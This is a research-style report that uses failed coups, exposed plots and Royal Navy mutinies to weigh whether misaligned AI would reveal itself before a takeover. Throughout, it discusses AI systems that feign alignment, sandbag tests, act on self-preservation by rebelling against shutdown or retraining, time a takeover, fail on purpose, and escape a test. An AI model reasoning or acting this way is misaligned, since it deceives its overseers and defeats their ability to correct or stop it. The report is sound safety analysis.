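# Failed coups and exposed plots before successful seizures of power, and what they suggest about early warnings from misaligned AI

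## Coups, plots and the question they raise about AI

In a Munich beer hall on 8 November 1923, Adolf Hitler and several hundred armed followers tried to seize the government of Bavaria as the first step toward a march on Berlin. The Beer Hall Putsch collapsed the next day, and a court later sent him to prison. On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor of Germany.

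In other countries too, some successful seizures of power came some years after a failed attempt or a plot that the police uncovered. Others came with no such warning. How common each pattern is, and why, bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that a weak AI system with harmful aims would reveal them well before any AI was strong enough to take power from people. Others expect such a system to behave well until nobody could stop it. No AI has yet taken over a state, so this report draws on the record of human conspirators instead.

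### What counts as a coup

According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, most scholars of coups follow the definition that Powell and Thyne published in 2011 in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. After comparing fourteen earlier datasets, Powell and Thyne defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive.

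Each part of the definition excludes some events. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister. Idi Amin's removal from Uganda in 1979 was not a coup, because a foreign army, Tanzania's, drove him out. The overthrow of Iran's Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 does count, because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA helped. A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008 was not attempting a coup, since he broke no law. The definition does include civilians in office, such as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 coup attempt failed because too little of the army would join. Powell and Thyne point out that counting only coups by soldiers would omit cases like Dia's and so bias the data towards successes.

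Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but rejected this test because it requires knowing the plotters' motives, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for the sake of democracy.

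*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016), from the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, sets a longer test, requiring the new executive to exercise effective authority for a month. If a junta falls after two weeks to a second group of officers, who then rule for years, the country has had two successful coups under the seven-day rule. The one-month rule would instead count a failed attempt followed by a success, which is the sequence at issue here.

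A failed attempt is an open bid for power that either does not remove the ruler or does not hold power for the minimum time. A plot is a plan to seize power on which nobody has yet openly acted. Powell and Thyne leave out plots because large news organisations often miss them and because governments have an incentive to invent or inflate them as a pretext for repression. For example, when Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged conspiracy, no outsider could tell whether the officers would ever have acted. The exclusion is sensible for their purposes, but it means that the standard dataset cannot show how often discovery stops a plot.

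Two other collections address this gap by including plots. Marshall and Marshall code plots that officials reported as thwarted separately from those that officials only alleged, often without much of a trial. They are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, sorts events into realized coups, attempted coups and conspiracies.

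Neither Powell and Thyne nor Marshall and Marshall count a revolution, a lawful appointment or an election victory as a coup. Powell and Thyne want to study illegal action by insiders, whereas mass uprisings and civil wars involve different people with different motives. Marshall and Marshall list such events separately, including the Khmer Rouge victory in Cambodia in 1975 and the fall of Nicaragua's Somoza regime in 1979. They also flag what they call auto-coups, in which a sitting ruler overturns the constitution, which Powell and Thyne exclude.

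These exclusions make it harder to tell whether failure comes before success, because someone who fails by one route may try another. Counting only coups will therefore understate how often failed plotters later gained power. Even if Powell and Thyne's data went back far enough, they would exclude both Hitler's failed attempt in 1923, because he held no state office, and his appointment in 1933, because it was lawful. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and was elected president in 1998, so a list of coups would include only his failure.

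### Misaligned AI, treacherous turns and warning shots

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they judge it largely by its behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is compatible with more than one underlying goal. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, explains that people who detect misalignment will often shut the system down or modify it, and that either step can prevent it from achieving its goals. A system able to work this out would generally prefer to hide its misalignment.

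In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he called the treacherous turn. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it grows more capable, but once it is strong enough it strikes without warning and pursues its own goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces the idea through *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom according to how warmly each daughter professes to love him. The two who flatter Lear turn on him once they have the land.

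*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) breaks Bostrom's scenario into stages. At low intelligence, the AI does only simple tasks that people want done, so it doesn't matter if its values differ from theirs. At an intermediate level, it understands that its values differ, that people would reprogram it or switch it off if it acted on them, and that it can successfully pretend to share people's values. At a high level, it takes control and stops pretending.

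Only the middle stage resembles a coup plot, because the AI then has an intention that somebody might discover. Not every treacherous turn has such a stage. Bostrom also imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being useful and pleasant, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already strong enough to act by then, there was never a plot to uncover. *Scheming AIs* uses the term "strategic betrayal" only for treacherous turns that involve deliberate pretence, and the history of coups is relevant only to those.

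Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that the pretence would work. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he argued that a system with limited computing resources would find human values much easier to acquire than to fake. Baum and colleagues developed this into a scenario they called the sordid stumble, in which an AI that lacks the values people want reveals this through its behaviour before it becomes able to deceive them. They add that detection also depends on how closely people watch, so a clumsy deceiver may go unnoticed if nobody is looking hard, and a skilled one may be caught if people are. The same is largely true of coups, where detection depends on the ruler and the secret police as well as on the disloyal officers.

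A warning shot is a visible failure that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. People disagree about how much has to go wrong for an event to qualify. In a 2020 discussion under the LessWrong post *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, required a deployed system to cause obvious harm in the real world, which rules out deception that researchers find in a laboratory. Rohin Shah would include laboratory findings if they could bring experts to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo drew the distinction that matters most here, between strong warning shots, in which an AI tries to take over and fails, and weak ones, which are anything less, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. He separated them because he thought weak warning shots would probably make institutions only moderately more careful, while strong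 ones would make them much more careful.

Shah gave a probability for each level of the scale: 95 per cent for an incident that does a little damage and costs some trust, 90 per cent for one comparable to a punishable offence, 60 per cent for major damage that would be huge news, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world. These were personal judgements. Shah assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems capable of each kind of harm were doing a significant amount of work. The drop from 60 to 20 per cent is still instructive, because Shah was the participant arguing that warnings should be expected.

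In that discussion, Kokotajlo used "sordid stumbles" to mean failed takeovers. This report uses the phrase as Baum and colleagues did, so a stumble need not involve any bid for power. Its closest human counterpart is an exposed plot, or an officer whose disloyalty shows before any plot exists. A strong warning shot corresponds to a failed coup.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

"Most plots fail" and "most successful coups had a forerunner" sound like two ways of putting the same fact. They are independent claims, and so is a third, that people who fail tend to be followed by people who succeed. Each has its own denominator:

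- The exposure rate is the share of all plots that the authorities or others find out before launch.
- The prior-warning rate is the share of successful seizures that came after an exposed plot or a failed attempt in the same state.
- The later-success rate is the share of failed attempts that a successful seizure followed, whether by the same people or by others.

Suppose a world has 20 countries and 100 plots, each of which is eventually exposed, fails in the open or succeeds. In the first case, the plots cluster. Eleven countries have all 80 of the exposed plots, and one of the eleven also has ten failed attempts followed by a successful coup. The other nine countries each have a single plot, which goes undetected and succeeds. Only one of the ten successful coups therefore came after an exposed plot or failed attempt in the same country, even though the exposure rate is 80 per cent, a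 figure that might make an official feel safe. The later-success rate is 100 per cent, because all ten failures happened in the one country where a success followed.

The same totals could also be spread evenly, with four exposed plots in every country. An attempt then fails in ten countries and succeeds in the other ten. Exposure is still 80 per cent, but now every success comes after exposed plots, and no failed attempt is followed by a success.

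Every successful coup can follow an exposed plot even if the exposure rate is low. Suppose each country exposes its first plot, misses the next three, which all succeed, and defeats the fifth only after it has been launched. Four in five plots then escape detection, but all 60 successful coups still come after an exposed plot.

| Invented world | Exposed / failed / succeeded | Exposure rate | Prior-warning rate | Later-success rate |
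|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered plots | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Evenly spread plots | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Few exposures | 20 / 20 / 60 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

In the evenly spread world, the prior-warning rate is perfect, but the ten countries that escaped a successful coup had exposed just as many plots as the ten that did not. A ruler there who uncovered a plot learned nothing about whether a successful coup was coming. Where plots are common, nearly every successful coup will follow one by chance alone, so a high prior-warning rate means little unless it is compared with how often plots are exposed in states where no successful coup follows.

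These rates are harder to measure in real data than in an invented world. Calculating the exposure rate requires a count of all plots, including those the plotters dropped, and nobody has that count. The other two rates depend on how far back or forward one looks. Hitler became chancellor a little over nine years after his failed coup, so a ten-year window would catch the connection but a five-year window would miss it.

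The sides in the AI debate depend on different rates, and not always on the ones they cite. The hopeful view, which expects sordid stumbles, needs a high prior-warning rate, meaning that weaker systems reveal their misalignment before the first one that could succeed. It also needs a low later-success rate, since a warning helps only if people act on it in time. People who hold this view are likely to cite a high exposure rate as evidence that concealment is hard, but that rate alone doesn't support their conclusion. If people catch ninety-nine misaligned systems and miss the one that is able to win, the exposure rate is 99 per cent and the outcome is a catastrophe.

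Believers in the treacherous turn can accept that most plots come to light, because they think clumsy plotters get caught while capable ones wait. For their view to hold, the prior-warning rate must be low, especially for plotters who could judge their own chances. Some more pessimistic people accept that warnings occur but deny that they do much good. For that view to hold, the prior-warning rate and the later-success rate must both be high.

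The most informative cases for AI are countries' first successful seizures of power. A state can go through several coups, each a warning of the next, but a successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to use the lesson.

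## The view that weak plotters move too soon and are exposed

The hopeful view requires some misaligned AI to give itself away before the first one that could successfully take over. There are three reasons to expect this: a weak AI may be bad at pretending to be aligned, it may overrate its chances of taking over, or it may know its chances are poor and try anyway because its developers will soon retrain or replace it. The last two would produce failed takeovers, which are the strongest kind of warning, while bad pretending would usually produce a milder one.

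### Pretending may be harder than sincerity

In a 2015 essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, Goertzel argued that human values are easier to acquire than to fake under certain conditions. His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system that rises from below human intelligence to the human level while people consistently and thoroughly teach it their values through real interactions. The system must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Goertzel thought such a system would very probably come to act on human values genuinely.

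Goertzel's reason is that human values consist of beliefs and judgements that depend on one another. A system that holds these values can act on them directly, but one that is pretending has to work out what a sincere system would do, keep track of its own aims, and make each new pretence consistent with the earlier ones. He compared this to a web of lies, which quickly becomes hard to maintain, and to people who settle in a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it.

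He was building on an argument by Richard Loosemore about AIs that misapply their instructions. Suppose an AI is asked to make people happy and responds by rewiring their brains, while fully understanding that nobody meant this. Loosemore argued that such an AI would have made the same kind of mistake all along. It might have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one, and its makers would have noticed long before it became dangerous. That is a good reason to expect early signs of a general defect in following instructions, but it doesn't cover an AI that follows instructions well and has other aims.

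Goertzel predicted only that an AI would be sincere. Predicting that it would be exposed takes a further step, which Armstrong and a co-author set out before criticising it. On this argument, an AI starts out knowing little about people or their values, so its first lies are transparent and people catch it. Only a tiny share of its possible behaviours would deceive anyone, and it would have to be extraordinarily capable to hit on one at the first attempt.

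An AI that tries to hide an ability could expose itself by misjudging what it can do. To score a chosen low mark on a test, it must know which questions it could have answered. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that language models overestimate themselves, and inferred that a model trying this would score below its target, probably by enough for people to notice. If a model believes it can answer 90 questions out of 100 and wants to score 50, it will deliberately get 40 wrong. If it can really answer only 70, it will also get some of the 50 it meant to get right wrong by accident, and score well below 50.

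Armstrong and the co-author doubt that an AI's first lie has to be clumsy. They imagine a company that trains an AI to choose unbiased news stories, using readers' labels of "biased" and "unbiased" as the measure. The AI actually learns to collect "unbiased" labels. By trial and error, it may discover that including one blatantly slanted story among twenty others makes some readers label the rest unbiased. It then learns which stories work on which kinds of reader, and later how to shift readers' opinions so that they give the label more freely. It never decides to start lying. It can even learn to conceal its abilities in this way, if readers resent stories that seem too human and reward it for writing worse ones.

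A commenter on their post replied that developers could test for this behaviour by putting the AI in a world with simulated people it could manipulate. The AI would then either manipulate them and be caught, or have to hold back deliberately. This is a fair answer where developers run such tests, but exposure then depends on the developers' effort rather than on how hard it is to lie.

Goertzel's condition about spare computing power is also hard to rely on. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum reference page, many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, while relatively few reward it for having exactly human goals. An AI could therefore become good at pretending to have human values before it actually has them. Goertzel set aside systems that learn purely from rewards because he thought them too inefficient to become practical general intelligences. Developers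 now use rewards heavily, but they apply them to models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That training gives a model a detailed picture of how decent people talk, which may make human values easier both to learn and to imitate. The argument from incompetence is plausible for weak systems but much less reassuring for systems near the human level.

### The most optimistic AI attacks first

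According to the argument from overconfidence, a single AI that overestimates its chances could attack too soon, even if most AIs judge theirs well. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, illustrated this with a simulation in which a thousand AIs secretly plot against humanity. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach some target chance of victory, say 80 per cent, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is ten years. The AIs' estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. Over many runs, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to ten.

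The average guess is accurate, but the date of the first attack depends on the earliest guess, which is far below the average when there are many guesses. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The first attack is therefore expected at about 3.5 years (10 − 3.24 × 2). This is slightly below the most common result because a few runs include an exceptionally rash AI.

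The effect weakens as the number of plotters falls. With ten AIs, titotal found that the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years, still almost never with enough preparation. With three, titotal saw a decent chance that the first attack would come on time, after the full ten years, and about an equal chance that it would come at least four years early. The actual chances are one in eight and about one in fifteen.

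All these results assume that each AI's error is independent of the others'. AIs that share training data, methods or an entire set of weights will tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two guesses is 0.9, a shared error accounts for nine-tenths of the variance. The remaining tenth, which differs between AIs, has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or 0.63 years. The earliest of 1,000 guesses is on average 3.24 times that, or about two years, below the mean. The expected first attack therefore moves from year 3.5 to about year 8.

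| Plotting AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance that it comes more than two years early | Chance that nobody attacks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, independent | 3.5 years | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 10, independent | 6.9 years | 82% | 0.1% |
| 3, independent | 8.3 years | 40% | 12.5% |
| 1,000, correlation 0.9 | 8.0 years | about 50% | 14% |

In the simulation, a thousand AIs with a correlation of 0.9 attack no earlier, on average, than four independent ones. The number of different misaligned models matters far more than the number of copies running. titotal expects many such models, built by different groups in different ways, and would count successive versions of one company's model separately. This expectation is reasonable if misalignment is common. The simulation is much less reassuring if only a few models are misaligned, or if most of them were derived from the same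 parent model.

An early attack may also succeed. An AI that attacks at year 8 instead of year 10 has missed its target of an 80 per cent chance of winning, but its chance may still be good. The simulation has no rule for how the odds of winning grow with preparation. Failure seems a fair guess for an attack after 3.5 of the ten years, but it is much less obvious for one after eight.

In a second version of the simulation, the weaker AIs arrive first. Developers release models over five years, during which the preparation a model actually needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of its estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the early models estimated less accurately and had a head start.

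titotal also found settings in which the capable AIs win. Releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. Even an early model that guesses three standard deviations too low would then wait about 70 years, by which time accurate and much faster successors have already struck. When titotal cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the same rash model would attack at about year 40, and the first attack was again premature. So the early models must be wrong by enough to overtake the improvement in later ones. A sudden leap in ability would defeat the argument in a similar way, as titotal accepts, unless some AIs below the level of the leap had already attacked.

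Shared errors support the hopeful view if they all lean towards optimism, and there is some evidence that they do. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. When asked for a new estimate after each step of longer software tasks, several leading models grew more overconfident as they went along. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents judged their own work after finishing it. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted success 77 per cent of the time and succeeded 22 per cent of the time. A November review, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), describes similar failures of self-assessment as common in current models.

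In the most relevant of these experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. Each contract paid a dollar for solving a programming task and charged a dollar for failing, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. They found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but worse than they could have been because those estimates were too high. The simulation requires agents like these, which reason sensibly but overestimate their chances.

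The same experiment also weakens the hopeful view, because it suggests that an overconfident model can still learn caution. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, which was the right level, even though it remained overconfident. titotal considered whether AIs would wait for near-certainty before attacking, and answered that they would not all be so careful. That may be right, but if developers train most of their models in similar ways, caution could be as widely shared as overconfidence. The tasks were also ordinary programming jobs with quick, clear results, and the models tested are now at least a year old. Nobody knows how well a model would judge its odds against a whole civilisation.

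Real incidents so far do not settle whether weak AI plotters would move too soon and be exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that many people called this a warning shot, but a security expert quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) thought the models were cheating on an assigned task, not rebelling.

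### An AI facing replacement may gamble

Even an AI that judges its odds perfectly might attempt a takeover before it is likely to succeed. The post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* imagines a new model, which it calls GPT-5 (the real one did not yet exist), that has just finished its initial training and is being tested. The model has goals and understands its situation. It knows that its developers will soon train it further, producing a near-copy that probably has different goals. It also suspects that a rival company is building a competitor, and it can't rule out that one already exists. If it does nothing, its goals may have no influence on the future. The post concludes that the model would probably do best to attempt a takeover, even if it was very unlikely to succeed.

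*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* reaches the same conclusion more briefly, and adds that the prize may be so valuable to the AI that even a small chance of winning it is worth taking. An AI in testing also has to act while people are watching it closely, so a failed attempt is more likely to be noticed.

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models how the risk of shutdown raises an AI's incentive to rebel. The AI earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step. If it never rebels, its expected total reward is *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it takes over at once, it loses an amount *C* and then runs without interruption, for a total of γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*. With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, cooperation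 is worth about 50*r* and takeover 99*r* − *C*, so the AI rebels if *C* is below about 49*r*. With no risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 100*r*, and the AI never gains by rebelling.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, that failure ends in shutdown, and that the attempt has no other downside. Rebellion is then worth 99*rs*, and an AI that expects to be shut down sooner will accept worse odds. At a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the AI needs about a 51 per cent chance of winning before it will try. At a 10 per cent risk, it needs 9 per cent, and at a 50 per cent risk, only 2 per cent.

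In this model the odds never improve, so there is no reason to delay. A real AI might grow stronger, or its successors might, and it would have to weigh that against the risk of losing its chance. *Can the AI afford to wait?* compares how fast the AI's chances rise with the rate of "goal decay", the gradual loss of its present goal through further training. Its developers may also apply new safety techniques to it, or drop the model because a better one has appeared. The post's guess is that the risk of being dropped for outside reasons is smaller than the risk from training. But a weak AI can do little about being dropped, so that risk sets a minimum level of urgency.

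How fast a goal would decay is uncertain. An AI that behaves well in training for its own hidden reasons might keep its goal, because the goal no longer affects its score and so training would not push against it. The post questions this, since training would not act to preserve the goal either and could alter it by accident. A sufficiently clever AI might manipulate its own training to protect its goal. If it could do this before it could attempt a takeover, it would have less need to hurry.

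The argument reverses if the AI expects its successors to share enough of its goals. Suppose a takeover today has a 2 per cent chance of success. If the AI waits, its exact goal has a 1 per cent chance of surviving in a system with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 0.5 per cent of a complete victory, so the AI does better to attack. But suppose it also thinks that, if its own goal is lost, later AIs with somewhat different goals will bring about on average 5 per cent of what it wants. Waiting is now worth about 5.5 per cent. If a failed attack would alarm people into preventing those later AIs from taking power, the weak AI does better to keep quiet.

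*A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes the pessimistic case as one in which a weak AI would prefer a misaligned successor to people solving the alignment problem. The AI would then have a motive to help conceal that successor's aims. Similarly, a human conspirator might stay silent because younger officers share the cause.

*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* suggests that developers could make successive models' goals differ by changing each model's structure and the random numbers that start its training. If that worked, a misaligned model couldn't rely on its successors to pursue its goals, so it would have reason to act before it was replaced. But developers often make a new version by training an existing model further, and an AI might reasonably expect such a descendant to resemble it. No one knows how much the goals of two models trained on similar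 data with similar methods would overlap. The AI would have to guess whether its successors would share its goals, and so whether to wait or act early.

The argument also assumes that a weak AI has stable goals and would act to protect them. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* thought it extremely unlikely that AIs would have fixed goals, in which case they would not rebel to protect them. Another expected the first AIs capable of a takeover to vary, with some attacking early and others waiting, whether or not that was rational. A third thought that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally overall, though less capable AIs would probably do reckless things before then. If the third commenter is right, overconfidence would mainly expose AIs that posed little danger, and the hopeful view would depend more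 on desperation to expose the more dangerous ones.

### Bargaining and persuasion instead of takeover

Another commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* pointed out that people rarely contemplate taking over the world, and that an agent weaker than everyone else combined would normally try something less risky first. An AI with unusual goals could trade with people, ask for legal rights, or argue publicly for what it values. Its arguments might still influence people after its developers had deleted or retrained it. This considerably weakens the argument from desperation, since a model facing replacement has options besides a hopeless attack and silence.

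Open bargaining, though, would warn people almost as well as a failed attack, and with much less harm. An AI that offers its cooperation in return for something has to admit that it wants something its developers did not intend it to want. The developers would then learn of the misalignment while they could still correct it.

That is also why the AI might not make the offer. Its developers could listen to the confession and then retrain it. The AI would need some assurance that they would keep their side of a bargain, and they would need the same from the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that a binding commitment could prevent conflict, but that the AI may later be able to outthink whatever enforces it. *Treacherous Turn* describes an AI that trades with people while it is weak and stops when it can take what it wants by force. In that case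 bargaining would postpone the attempt until the AI was stronger, whereas the hopeful view depends on the AI making its attempt while it is still weak.

Persuasion can also be less open than the commenter supposed. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* imagines an AI that urges its developers to stop training new models because the next one could kill everybody. The warning might be true, but if the AI left out that it also wanted to prevent a rival from replacing it, its developers would learn something about the danger of the next model and nothing about the current one.

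## The view that capable plotters wait until they can win

An AI that warns people about its successor while hiding its own motive is already controlling what they know about it. Nick Bostrom expected a capable AI with its own aims to control this information consistently, so that the period before a takeover would look reassuring.

### Why good behaviour proves little

Bostrom's argument rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent system could want almost anything. The second is that systems with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, because staying in operation and having resources help with nearly any goal. While an AI is weak, people can switch it off, retrain it or deny it computing power, so it has good reason to be helpful whatever it ultimately wants. Its helpfulness is therefore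 weak evidence about its goals. A treacherous turn would change the AI's conduct without changing those goals.

A clean test record may be only weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose developers think, before testing a model, that there is a 50 per cent chance that it is aligned, a 30 per cent chance that it is misaligned and bad at hiding it, and a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned and good at hiding it. If the model passes, they can rule out a clumsy deceiver, and the chance that it is aligned rises to 50/70, or 71 per cent. Further tests of the same kind do not raise it, because a skilled deceiver passes them all. A more capable model is less likely to be clumsy. If the chances are instead 5 per cent for a clumsy deceiver and 45 per cent for a skilled one, passing raises the chance that the model is aligned only to 50/95, or 53 per cent. To learn more, the developers would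 need another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings that it could not prepare for.

Experience with weaker systems could make people even more trusting. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a period when driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians because their AIs judge badly. Better AIs make fewer of these mistakes, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. By the time a laboratory builds a general AI, the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on further progress. The laboratory tests its AI in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and then releases it. Even frequent early failures could therefore mislead people, because greater intelligence reduces accidents caused by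 incompetence but doesn't make a system safer when the danger comes from its goals.

An AI could even fail on purpose. Bostrom describes one that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its makers to give the next system similar goals. It malfunctions in some interesting or reassuring way, and the engineers who examine it trust the next system more because they believe they have learned something valuable.

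*Treacherous Turn* distinguishes between when an AI can resist being shut down or altered and when it can take what it wants by force. If the ability to resist came much earlier, an AI might drop its pretence while people could still fight it, giving them a warning, though a late one.

### Three skills and the order in which they arrive

Bostrom explains why a capable AI would wait but leaves open whether a less capable one might try first and fail. Daniel Kokotajlo took up this question in the 2020 LessWrong discussion of warning shots. Hubinger had written that a warning shot for deception was unlikely. Rohin Shah objected that this assumed AIs as a group would jump suddenly from barely managing to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover.

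Kokotajlo answered that no jump was necessary. He distinguished skill at taking over the world, at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover would currently work, all of which could improve gradually. If AIs became good at deception and judgement before they could take over, they would know that an attempt would fail and would hide their aims until one would work, so their first attempt would succeed.

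Suppose that, on an invented scale of capability, AIs can deceive people reliably from level 40, accurately judge their chances of taking over from level 60, and take over from level 100.

| Level of the AI | Deceives reliably | Judges its chances | Can take over | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | No | No | No | Clumsy lies |
| 40 to 60 | Yes | No | No | Good behaviour, or a failed takeover |
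| 60 to 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Good behaviour |
| Above 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A successful takeover |

An AI between 40 and 60 can hide a plan but can't tell whether it will work. Besides the right order, Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires AIs in this range to hold back, either because they don't yet want power or because they are so far from being able to win that even an AI with poor judgment could see it. The conclusion could also hold if no AI falls in this range. Developers release one model at a time, so even if the underlying trend is smooth, one model might be at level 35 and the next at level 65.

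Hubinger gave another reason to expect deceptive AIs to stay hidden. He accepted that one might gamble if it feared that a rival or a replacement would take away its chance. But if the deceptive AIs had similar goals and could coordinate, they could all wait for the best moment and then act together. Shah asked why their misaligned goals should be similar, and thought Hubinger was assuming that any system inclined to deceive would be able to hide it. Hubinger replied that developers would presumably catch an incompetent deceiver in training and not deploy it. Catching one in training falls outside his definition of a warning shot, but it is close to what the hopeful view predicts.

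### The captain and the crew

Kokotajlo supported his argument with an analogy to mutiny. A ship's captain who suspects that the crew might mutiny probably won't see a small mutiny first, because disloyal sailors will keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. For that, morale must be low enough, enough of the crew must dislike the captain, and enough of them must know that the others feel the same. A mutiny can then begin without any sudden change in the sailors' skill or disloyalty.

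Shah pointed out that people deceive one another in small ways all the time, whereas the same reasoning would imply that nobody deceives anybody until they can take over the world. He expected AIs to behave as people do. Kokotajlo replied that small betrayals usually bring punishment. If an AI tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the executive would try to get it back and would at least shut the AI down. The trick would make sense only if the AI gained something that lasted after it was caught, or had a short-term goal it could achieve before anyone noticed. For a lasting gain, it might spend the money on lobbying for legal rights or on building a copy of itself in North Korea.

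Shah conceded that the mutiny was a fair analogy for a failed attempt to take over the world. But he already thought such a failed attempt was unlikely, and he didn't think the absence of such attempts mattered much for predicting the future. He was counting on smaller deceptions to alert people. To use the analogy, we therefore need to know whether real sailors who meant to seize a ship kept their plans secret, and whether they gave themselves away in smaller matters.

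### What sailors did

Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, collected 62 mutinies in Britain's Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820 in which the crew seized a ship or stopped it from operating. In 45 of them the sailors were in effect on strike, and in the other 17 they seized the ship hoping to escape the navy. About 65 per cent of the mutinies happened in harbours and anchorages, where it was hard to steal a warship but easier to get an admiral's attention. In about half of all the mutinies, the mutineers achieved at least one of their stated goals.

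Most of these sailors wanted to bargain, so they had to state their demands. In 1793 the crew of the *Winchelsea* wrote to the admiral at Spithead, an anchorage off Portsmouth, that they would never go to sea under their captain. The next morning 44 of them barricaded themselves below deck. The navy flogged two men but also gave the ship a new captain. Neale (1990), in *Forecastle and Quarterdeck*, a study of the navy from 1793 to 1814, considers this kind of protest far more typical than a violent seizure.

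Sailors of the Channel Fleet also complained in writing before they mutinied at Spithead in April 1797. By early March they had sent anonymous petitions about their pay and conditions to their commander, Lord Howe, who was ill in Bath. Howe suspected a few troublemakers, and an inquiry he requested supported this suspicion. According to Crossland's *Echoes of a historic mutiny* (1997), Howe thought the petitions were the work of one malcontent because they seemed to be in the same handwriting, but More Than Nelson's *Mutiny at Spithead* (2025) describes the handwriting as differing from one petition to another. Howe then had second thoughts, and on 22 March he took the petitions to the Admiralty, which ran the navy.

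On 13 April a Captain Patton boarded Howe's flagship, found the crew openly discussing the petitions, and signalled to London that a mutiny was brewing. The Admiralty decided to send the fleet to sea. Lord Bridport, who had replaced Howe, warned that the men would sail only if their petitions were answered, and on 16 April the men refused to sail. *The Naval Mutinies of 1797*, a collection edited by Coats and MacDougall, faults both Howe and the Admiralty for mishandling the complaints and calls the mutiny the sailors' last resort. The sailors had been open about their grievances but had concealed who their organisers were and what they would do if nobody answered.

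Strikes like these suggest that Kokotajlo's analogy describes mutinies in general poorly. But his analogy is about crews that want to seize the ship, and they usually need to surprise the captain, which strikers don't. The record of such seizures supports him better, though still only partly.

Neale found only five ships whose crews seized them and took them to an enemy port between 1793 and 1814. On the *Hermione* in 1797, three sailors fell to their deaths while hurrying to escape a flogging. The next day the captain had some of their shipmates flogged for murmuring about the deaths, and that night the crew killed him and most of the officers. This left no time for a long conspiracy. The other four ships were small, and Neale suggests that secrets were harder to keep on larger ones.

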